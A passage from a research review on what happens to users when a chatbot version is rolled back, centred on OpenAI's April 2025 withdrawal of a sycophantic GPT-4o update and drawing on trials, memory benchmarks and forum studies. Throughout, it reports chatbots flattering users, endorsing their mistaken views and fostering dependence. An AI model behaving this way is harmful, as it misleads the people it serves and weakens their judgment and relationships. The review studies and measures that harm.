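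A rollback is also an update, but its score can differ from that of the update it reverses. Suppose that the old version answers 80 of 100 kinds of question correctly, the new version answers 85, and both answer the same 70. The original update keeps 70 of the old version's 80 correct answers, for a score of 0.88. The rollback keeps 70 of the new version's 85, for a score of 0.82, and loses the 15 kinds that only the new version got right. Users who kept their old expectations are safe, since those expectations fit the restored model. Users who learned to rely on the new version for those 15 kinds will now accept some wrong answers. For example, OpenAI had intended the April 2025 update to make better use of fresher data, so someone could have come to rely on it for recent events.

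Such learning takes practice, though. The workers in the game saw the result of each decision immediately, over dozens of rounds. Few chatbot users get such clear feedback, so using a model for a few days would probably teach them much less about where it fails.

### Prompts written for another version

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing what happens to people's prompts when an old model returns. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer.

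The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3, but achieved only about half of the full gain. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Running prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2 resembles a rollback, and these prompts did about as well there as those written for DALL-E 2. The difference was 0.0020 (p = 0.56), which implies a margin of error of about 0.007 either way, so the test could have missed a modest loss.

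People who adapt their prompts to a better model may therefore lose the benefit when the old model returns, without ending up worse off than before. But the participants were adding detail, which a weaker model can fail to use. When users instead add an instruction to work around a fault, the restored model may still be able to follow it, even though the instruction is no longer needed.

Suppose a draft deserves 6 out of 10, and the withdrawn version's flattery adds 3 points to its rating. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also somewhat sycophantic, so suppose it adds 1 point. While the withdrawn version is still in use, a user writes "be critical" in their custom instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. This instruction lowers each rating by 3 points.

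| | Verdict without the line | Verdict with "be critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn version | 9 | 6 |
| Restored version | 7 | 4 |

The saved line corrects the verdict exactly during the fault. After the rollback, it makes the verdict 2 points too low, whereas without it the verdict would be only 1 point too high. A correction like this helps only if it subtracts less than twice the remaining flattery. Unlike a habit or a loss of trust, it does not wear off, because the software applies it until the user removes it.

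No published data appear to show or rule out this overcorrection. The example assumes that the line has the same effect on both versions, but a model might interpret "be critical" as a request for honesty, in which case the line would change the verdict less in the version that flatters less. A developer could test this without involving users by running a few hundred drafts through both versions, with and without the line, and comparing the verdicts with those of human editors. Until someone does, an instruction that names a standard, such as "compare this with published novels", seems safer than one that only makes the verdict harsher.

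### What stays in the account

Custom instructions remain as the user wrote them, but saved memories are notes that the software makes from conversations, and users may not know what is in them. Old conversations contain the withdrawn version's replies. If someone reopens a discussion of their business plan from the week of the fault, the restored model's input includes that version's praise for the plan.

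Shared prompt templates can spread the effect to people who never used the withdrawn version. For example, a team that added "do not compliment me" to a template during the fault may pass it to such a colleague. This would complicate a study of the rollback, because some people in the unexposed group would be using prompts written to counter the fault.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes one harm from stored material, which it calls memory-induced sycophancy. A system saves a user's belief or preference, retrieves it during a later task that does not mention it, and lets it shape the answer when it should not. Remembering that a user is vegetarian is useful when suggesting a recipe, but the user's belief that their novel is brilliant should not affect how the system judges the next chapter.

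In April 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy only in some cases. Later tests of other models and memory systems mostly found that memory worsens sycophancy more generally, though the size of the effect varies greatly.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) drew on two weeks of real conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The students asked everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest any fault on that person's part. Without any context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's were sycophantic. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised those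 rates by an estimated 45 and 33 percentage points. The rate rose by 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

The full conversations had less effect than the profiles on most models, adding 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude, though they added 25 for Llama. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the profiles' contents. For Gemini and Llama, even long conversations unrelated to the student increased sycophancy. The study shows that conversations held with one model can change another model's answers, which would have to happen for saved context to have an effect after a rollback. It does not test whether a flattering model leaves worse saved context than an ordinary one.

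*PersistBench* (2026) tested the effect of removing memories. Across five models and 200 test cases, sycophantic failures fell substantially but still occurred about 30% of the time on average. Memory therefore seems to strengthen a tendency the models already have. The 30% figure may be too high, because the AI grader had access to the user's stored beliefs even when the answering model did not.

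### Whether a flattering assistant leaves worse memories

The most relevant test for rollbacks is in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), by Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues. They generated conversations in which a simulated user held a mistaken view about science, medicine or morals, and then asked a model a related question with a known answer. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions the model got right without context but answered with the user's mistake when given context. The context was either the full conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had made from it.

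They also varied how the assistant behaved in the earlier conversation. The supportive assistant can represent a flattering version that was withdrawn, and the ordinary one can represent the version users would otherwise have had. The table gives the rates of sycophancy on the moral questions.

| Earlier conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive assistant | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
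| Ordinary assistant | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Critical assistant | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Critical assistant, and the user admitted the mistake | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

When given the full conversation as context, the model was more than twice as likely to adopt the user's mistake if the earlier assistant had been supportive rather than ordinary. The increase was about 9 percentage points with the full conversation or MemOS, 8 with Zep and 3 with Mem0. This is the best evidence that a withdrawn version's flattery could influence the restored version through stored text. However, the conversations were artificial, and the effect was much smaller on the science and medical questions. On those, the model with the full conversation adopted the mistake 2.8% of the time after a supportive assistant and 1.5% after an ordinary one.

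Mem0 carried over the least of the earlier assistant's attitude but had high rates of sycophancy throughout. Bensal and colleagues attribute the high rates to its notes, which keep what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections. When they replaced the notes with summaries that covered both sides, the sycophancy rate after an ordinary assistant fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Such summaries make sense in normal use, but after a fault they might also preserve the assistant's flattery. The researchers did not test them with a supportive assistant.

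These results also help explain why the studies' findings differ for recent OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic when given the students' everyday conversations, while GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake on 41% of the moral questions when Mem0 supplied the notes. The studies used different models and measures, but the stored material also differed. Bensal and colleagues planted a mistake that was directly relevant to the next question, whereas most of what the students had asked was probably irrelevant to the conflicts in the test. After a rollback, saved context may therefore matter little for most questions but a great deal when someone returns to a subject they discussed while the model was faulty.

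A developer could delete everything the software saved during the fault, but that would also remove useful facts, such as a child's allergy. Automatically rewriting users' instructions is risky too. In one condition of the image experiment, GPT-4 silently revised people's prompts. Jahani and colleagues found that this removed 58% of the benefit of the better model, because the revisions added unwanted details or changed the meaning. A general warning to the model that memories may be only opinions reduced Mem0's rate on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but accuracy on a separate memory test fell by a point.

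It would be safer to show users the instructions and memories they added while the fault was present and let them decide what to keep. Users who have changed their minds about a plan the withdrawn version praised should also say so in the chat, where the memory system can record it. In the table, criticism from the assistant barely affected what Mem0 passed on, but when the user also admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

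## Randomized trials of flattering and companion-like chatbots

Deleting everything an account saved during a fault would not reverse any changes the conversations had caused in the user. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 looked for such changes by randomly assigning people either a chatbot that flattered or befriended them or a more reserved one. OpenAI withdrew similar behavior in April 2025, so the results indicate which effects a rollback might need to undo. They provide much less evidence on whether a rollback would undo those effects, because the researchers usually stopped measuring when participants' access to the chatbot ended.

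### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a single exchange in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. An earlier version (2025) included two of the experiments, with 1,604 people.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model 8–9% more, and their stated likelihood of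 using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, people imagined being someone whom online forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects on their judgments were larger, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 points for repair. These judgments did not differ significantly by whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or by whether people thought a human had written it. Making a sycophantic model sound less gushing without changing its verdicts would therefore probably not remove the effect.

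These figures may overstate what a rollback could change, because the comparison model disapproved of what people had done. Cheng and colleagues did not use a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval. A restored chatbot is unlikely to be so critical. The 11 commercial and open models the researchers tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and the flattering model in the live experiment was no more likely to endorse them than leading commercial systems. Rolling back a very sycophantic version to an ordinary one would be a smaller change than the one in the experiment.

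The experiments could not show how long the effects lasted. Cheng and colleagues questioned participants right after the conversation, then told them that the experiment had determined the model's opinion in advance. Even a brief effect could have lasting consequences, because a rollback can't undo an unapologetic letter that someone sent while the model was flattering. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the critical model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

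A single conversation may also affect people's political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in three experiments with 3,285 people covering four political topics and four language models, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and their confidence less justified.

### Three weeks of personal advice

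*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which is closer to a rollback. For the neutral version, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a second request removed any validating language. The study also included a challenging version, which questioned people's views, and a group with no AI.

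The main trial ran for three weeks with 1,364 American adults. Those with an AI had four conversations a week with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where people might be about to do something unwise and where uncritical support could do harm.

| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
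| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a 7-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

The two significant effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation each. The result for social satisfaction is also less certain because Ibrahim and colleagues planned it only as an exploratory measure. But the software reset the chat history after every conversation, so saved context cannot explain either effect. If the effects lasted after the AI was withdrawn, deleting its saved memories of users would not remove them.

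The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and continued for all three weeks, but it might not survive a rollback, because the weekly question was about the chatbot each person was using. Someone could rate a flattering chatbot almost as highly as a friend, then change their mind when it stopped flattering them. Lower satisfaction with other people seems more likely to persist, since a rollback doesn't change those people. Ibrahim and colleagues took their last measurements at the end of the three weeks, so they don't know whether either effect lasted.

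Two of their shorter experiments tested the effects of a single conversation. In one, 592 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral AI and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. In the other, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral AI. This contrasts with the results of Cheng and colleagues. The questions were different, but much of the gap in those earlier experiments may have come from the critical model making people doubt themselves.

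Ibrahim and colleagues also gave 500 people brief conversations with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and asked which they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Many users might therefore experience a rollback as a loss, and some might look for another chatbot that flatters them, so their exposure to sycophancy would continue after the rollback.

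### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the trials most informative about both the amount and the length of exposure, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied "relationship-seeking" behavior, in which a chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and shows a personal interest in the user.

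To control this behavior, they used a method called steering. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. From thousands of pairs of warm and reserved replies, Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, the steering vector *v*. They added a multiple of it to the activations *a* at one layer of the open model Llama-3.1-70B:

a′ = a + λv

The multiplier λ set the dose, from cold and formal at λ = −1, to the model's usual behavior at λ = 0, to its warmest at λ = 1. Unlike a written instruction, the vector was hard for users to override. When simulated users asked a steered model to behave differently, its relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given only instructions. Warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, so the trials tested the two behaviors together.

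In the larger trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly chose whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session, and 87% of them answered another survey about a month later.

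People found the warm versions (λ above 0) more engaging than the reserved ones (λ below 0). The gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, as people gradually tired of the warm versions and grew to like the reserved ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A short product test could therefore overestimate how much users will value a warmer model after a month.

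Attachment did not fade in the same way. Every week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This rating rose in all groups, slightly faster with warmer versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. But their sense that the AI understood them declined. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people instead felt slightly more understood over three weeks, especially by the sycophantic AI. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone who talked to an AI in that trial discussed personal matters, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy.

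Attachment was highest at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to λ = 0.28. So users might become more attached if a developer replaced an extremely affectionate chatbot with a moderately warm one.

The table compares the warm versions with the reserved ones in each trial. The differences are in points on 100-point scales, except for health, which is in standard deviations.

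| Outcome | Month of daily use | One session, about a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Not measured |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Not measured |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | Not measured |
| Expectation of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3, not significant |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 | +0.9, not significant |
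| Emotional health | 0.00 | No significant effect |
| Social health | +0.04, not significant | No significant effect |

A month of daily use did not noticeably improve or harm people's health, whichever version they used. For emotional health, the margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial would probably have detected even a small average effect. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

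The subject of the conversations sometimes mattered more than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Their emotional health was also slightly worse at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. If a faulty version encourages users to bring it more personal problems, the change in subject could affect their reliance more than the flattery does.

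### What the single session can show

In these trials, the people who had only one session most closely resemble users whose exposure has ended. A month after that session, the warmth of the version they had used made no significant difference to their health, their interest in AI companionship or their belief in AI consciousness. This is somewhat reassuring for users who had only one conversation with a faulty version.

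This result does not rule out a lasting effect on interest in companionship. The margin of error was probably at least 3 points either way, judging by the larger trial's precision, so the result is compatible with a lasting effect of 4 points, which would be most of the 5.8 points found after a month of use. The subject of conversation may also have mattered. People who had discussed a personal problem in their one session expected to seek AI companionship more than those who had discussed policy, by 2.7 points, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

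The two trials also differ in both the amount of exposure and the timing of measurement. One measured people right after about twenty conversations, and the other measured them a month after a single session. If the single session had little effect in the second trial, the effect may have faded or may never have been large. The second trial can't distinguish between these explanations because participants weren't asked the same questions right after the session. The first trial had no follow-up after the month of chatbot use, and that follow-up is the measurement that matters most for a rollback after long exposure.

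Kirk and colleagues measured one form of attachment at the end of both their single-session and month-long trials. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after one session. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

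### Five days with a personalized adviser

In a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The trial lasted almost exactly as long as the April 2025 fault. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

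In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session. They also found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and the average rating was about 4.2. By the end, people also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things. Personalization made no significant difference to closeness, competence or usefulness.

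Five days is therefore enough for people's attitudes towards a chatbot to change noticeably. But the trial had no group without an AI, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day. More importantly, both groups in a rollback study would use a chatbot, so the effects of familiarity from repeated use would cancel out, leaving only the difference between versions. That difference was close to zero for most outcomes in this trial.

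One exception was that, after the five days, people with the memory-based or unpersonalized version were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary showed no such decline for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of personal data may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. The difference between the questionnaire and unpersonalized versions was significant only for experts, but it suggests that versions of a chatbot can affect people's other relationships differently within a week. The last measurements came right after the fifth session, so it is not known whether the difference lasted.

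### Whether a few days would leave a measurable effect

Some of these effects appear quickly. Kirk and colleagues found that people using the warm versions saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points on a 100-point scale. This difference was present at the first measurement, after a week, and then stayed stable. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had four conversations in the first week, fewer than a heavy ChatGPT user might have in a day. The exponential learning model used earlier for product experiments, which has a 60-day time constant, would probably underestimate changes this rapid. Reliance and sadness about losing the AI took longer to build up, so a fast rollback should be better at preventing those.

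A few days with a sycophantic version would therefore probably have a measurable effect while they lasted, but the effect would be much harder to detect afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect on advice-seeking of 0.19 standard deviations. If five days produced half of that effect, and a third of this half remained a month after the rollback, the residual effect would be roughly 0.03 standard deviations. A similar share remained in the studies of phone use and political persuasion.

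The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = 15.7 / d²

For an effect of 0.03, this comes to about 17,000 people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340. A university trial of the usual size would most likely find no effect, whether or not a small lasting one existed. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find enough people, but it would also have to survey them, because usage records don't show how satisfied people are with their friends.

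The real difference could be even smaller, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one from which they had removed all validation, whereas the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic.

### Large effects on a few people

As with the London commuters, a small average effect can come from a few people. The fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that one person in ten became 1.9 points less satisfied and nobody else changed. On a 7-point scale, a drop of that size might be the difference between enjoying time with friends and barely tolerating it.

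Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects on their main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This counts against some obvious explanations of who is vulnerable, but it doesn't rule out a vulnerable minority with something else in common, such as a mental illness or a recent bereavement.

Kirk and colleagues examined individual trajectories more directly. They classified 23% of participants in the month-long trial as showing signs of dependency, because these people liked the AI less over time but became sadder about their conversations ending. One more person fell into this category for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a reserved one, and for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of policy with a reserved one.

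The label "dependency" overstates the evidence. The researchers classified people by the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone with a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness would count. The general rise in sadness in the last week would also have added people to this category. Still, the result shows that a version with no average effect on health can change how some people relate to it.

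Trials of this size could also miss rare but serious harm. About 800 people in the month-long trial used a warm version. If it seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 45% chance that none of the 800 was affected. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same rate would harm 500,000 people. The researchers also took precautions that made serious harm less likely. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts for the live experiment, and Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a session and report harm. Researchers monitor few users of ordinary chatbots, and some users talk to them for hours instead of ten minutes.

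### Following people after the flattery stops

Researchers could test a rollback by extending the three-week trial by two months. After the third week, they would switch half of the people using the sycophantic AI to the neutral one, under the same name, and leave the other half with the sycophantic AI. People who started with the neutral AI would keep using it. Researchers would measure the effect that remained after the switch by comparing the people who switched with those who had always used the neutral AI, and measure how much the switch helped by comparing them with those still using the sycophantic one.

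Such a trial could test two plausible predictions about satisfaction with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the decline in satisfaction was statistically linked to how close the AI came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. If this comparison causes the dissatisfaction, people's satisfaction should recover once the AI stops flattering them. But they might instead remember how easy it was to feel understood, and find both the new version and their friends disappointing.

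The switch itself could affect people. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's immediate well-being more than writing a journal did, particularly when the subject was negative. They warn that the trust behind this benefit makes users vulnerable if a developer updates the model without their consent. Users have protested when companies withdrew models they were attached to. If a follow-up began a week after the switch, researchers might therefore find lower well-being and mistake distress about the loss for a lasting effect of the flattery. Repeated measurements would help separate the two, since the distress may fade as people get used to a more reserved chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' participants came to like the reserved versions more over four weeks, although none had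 switched from a warm one.

The trial would also need to record whether participants looked for flattery elsewhere or asked the neutral version to be more supportive. Some would, and their exposure would not really have ended. With everyone's permission, researchers could also survey a friend or partner of each participant. If a participant reports being ready to make up after a quarrel with that person, the survey could check whether the participant actually apologized.

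## What is recorded about users after real chatbot withdrawals

Companies have withdrawn chatbot behavior from large numbers of users at once, and some of those users wrote about it publicly. Three withdrawals left the most evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update because it was faulty. In August 2025, it removed GPT-4o itself, and in 2023, the developer of the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. Many users liked what was removed in the last two cases, and the companies later returned it to some of them.

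### After the April 2025 rollback

Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published data on the users exposed to the April update. OpenAI's longer post covers training, testing and communication, but not whether people who had used the withdrawn version later behaved differently from people who had not. Outsiders tested the restored model instead. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity (CNN, 2025). The answer suggests that the model had improved, but it can't show whether someone whom the withdrawn version had called divine still believed it.

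OpenAI was already tracking how often people came back to ChatGPT, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, the company analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Without equivalent figures from the spring, we can't tell whether these numbers had risen or fallen since the rollback. The estimates also don't show how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

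Some of the effects that people associate with the April update began before it, so the weeks before the update can't serve as a baseline free of those effects. OpenAI says it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Sam Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

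In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise in May 2024, almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that a monitoring system could have detected the rise by October 2024, about half a year before the rollback. They don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise, since OpenAI launched other features, such as memory and a new voice mode, around the same time.

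Because of this trend, posts about attachment would probably be more common in June 2025 than in March even if the April update had no effect. The published analysis also averages posts over 30 days, so it is poorly suited to detecting a separate effect of an update that lasted five. Researchers could reanalyze the daily data, but they would still be measuring what people chose to post about, which can change even if their behavior doesn't.

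### What users later wrote about flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied complaints and praise from the same forum. They used 73 keywords related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025. They read some of these closely, then used word lists to estimate how often each theme appeared in the whole collection.

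| Theme | Approximate share of the discussion |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behavior | 9.96% |
| Serious concerns about sycophancy | 9.46% |
| Custom prompts or instructions to reduce it | 7.97% |
| Addiction | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust | 1.29% |
| Inflated self-importance or distorted self-image | 0.26% |

The 1.4% is a share of conversations that the researchers selected because they seemed to concern sycophancy, so it is not the rate of addiction among ChatGPT users. It includes people worrying about others, and the word lists could miss someone who described a compulsion in unusual terms. Noshin and colleagues call these figures estimates, not true rates.

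The collection also begins two months after the rollback, and GPT-5 was the default model for most of the period it covers. Users were sometimes unsure which version had done what. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. If users can't date the behavior reliably, their posts can't show which effects came from the five days in April.

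Some posts describe the kinds of lasting effect that experiments would predict. One person had stopped noticing compliments and looked straight for the substance of a reply. Another had given up personal conversations with AI. A third had been certain that a project would succeed, then learned that the chatbot flattered everyone, lost all motivation and quit. That person wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore." The distress began when the user discovered the flattery, so a rollback that publicized the fault could have triggered it.

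### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

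The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is informative because GPT-5 was less validating, so people who had used GPT-4o for a long time lost a flattering model. The protesters, at least, did not see the switch as the rollback of a fault.

*Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, is the most detailed study of the first protest. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some users had named the model and felt that the name didn't apply to its successor. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that losing their creative partner without notice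 was a huge blow to their business.

Lai also tested whether the way OpenAI made the change affected how people protested. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used rights language, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Grief language was only slightly more common in the first group, and the difference could be due to chance. Rights language appeared in 51.6% of the posts that described the change as "forced" or in similar terms, but there were only 31 such posts. The result fits the theory that people resist more when someone openly takes away their freedom. It could also reflect vocabulary, since someone who writes that a company forced something on them is likely to mention rights in the same post.

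The sample came from only 381 accounts, and the study followed none of them beyond the nine days. Wu covers a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting spiked in August, continued after GPT-4o returned, rose again when OpenAI announced the retirement, and was highest around the retirement. It then declined gradually, but the data end about six weeks after the retirement, too soon to tell how long the protest lasted.

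GPT-4o returned only for subscribers, and most people had no subscription. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT also confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Many people who kept posting therefore still had restrictions to protest, so it is unclear from their posts whether the first removal had a lasting effect or they were reacting to the continuing restrictions.

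Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship and 28% said that no other model was an equivalent replacement. These figures are provisional because Wu used another model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and has so far checked only the coding of reasons against a human's judgment, on a sample of 200.

Other studies suggest that people who were attached to GPT-4o reacted more strongly than those who used it as a tool. In the week after GPT-5's release, Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, lost conversations or the removal of GPT-4o. At least 30.5% of them involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, although such conversations made up less than 2% of ChatGPT use. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined Reddit discussions about AI companions before and after the same release. Posts about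 model changes rose sharply at the release and kept rising, while posts about people's relationships with their companions declined. The continued rise suggests more than a brief shock, but the mix of topics may also have changed because contented members stopped posting.

Part of what these users lost was the effort they had put into the relationship. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten people's rapport with GPT-4o and could not follow the private language they had built with it. Someone who has spent a year developing such a language still has the habit of using it after the model is gone, but it no longer works. Users may also misjudge what changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes in its title the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy.

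The protesters were a small share of ChatGPT's users. Shortly before the retirement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could not choose it. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study are about one for every 128,000 weekly users. But if OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment is roughly right, there were almost 200 attached users for every account that posted. The posts therefore overrepresent people with strong feelings, even though most people with such feelings are not in the sample.

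Some users also found ways to continue their exposure to the model's behavior. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own substitutes just before GPT-4o's retirement.

### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and many users treat theirs as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for all users worldwide without warning. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February 1 go back to their earlier companions.

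De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They surveyed 101 users from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses, giving Replika 64 points out of 100, a favorite brand 47 and a pet 75. Both groups were volunteers from the app's most active communities, so typical users were probably less attached.

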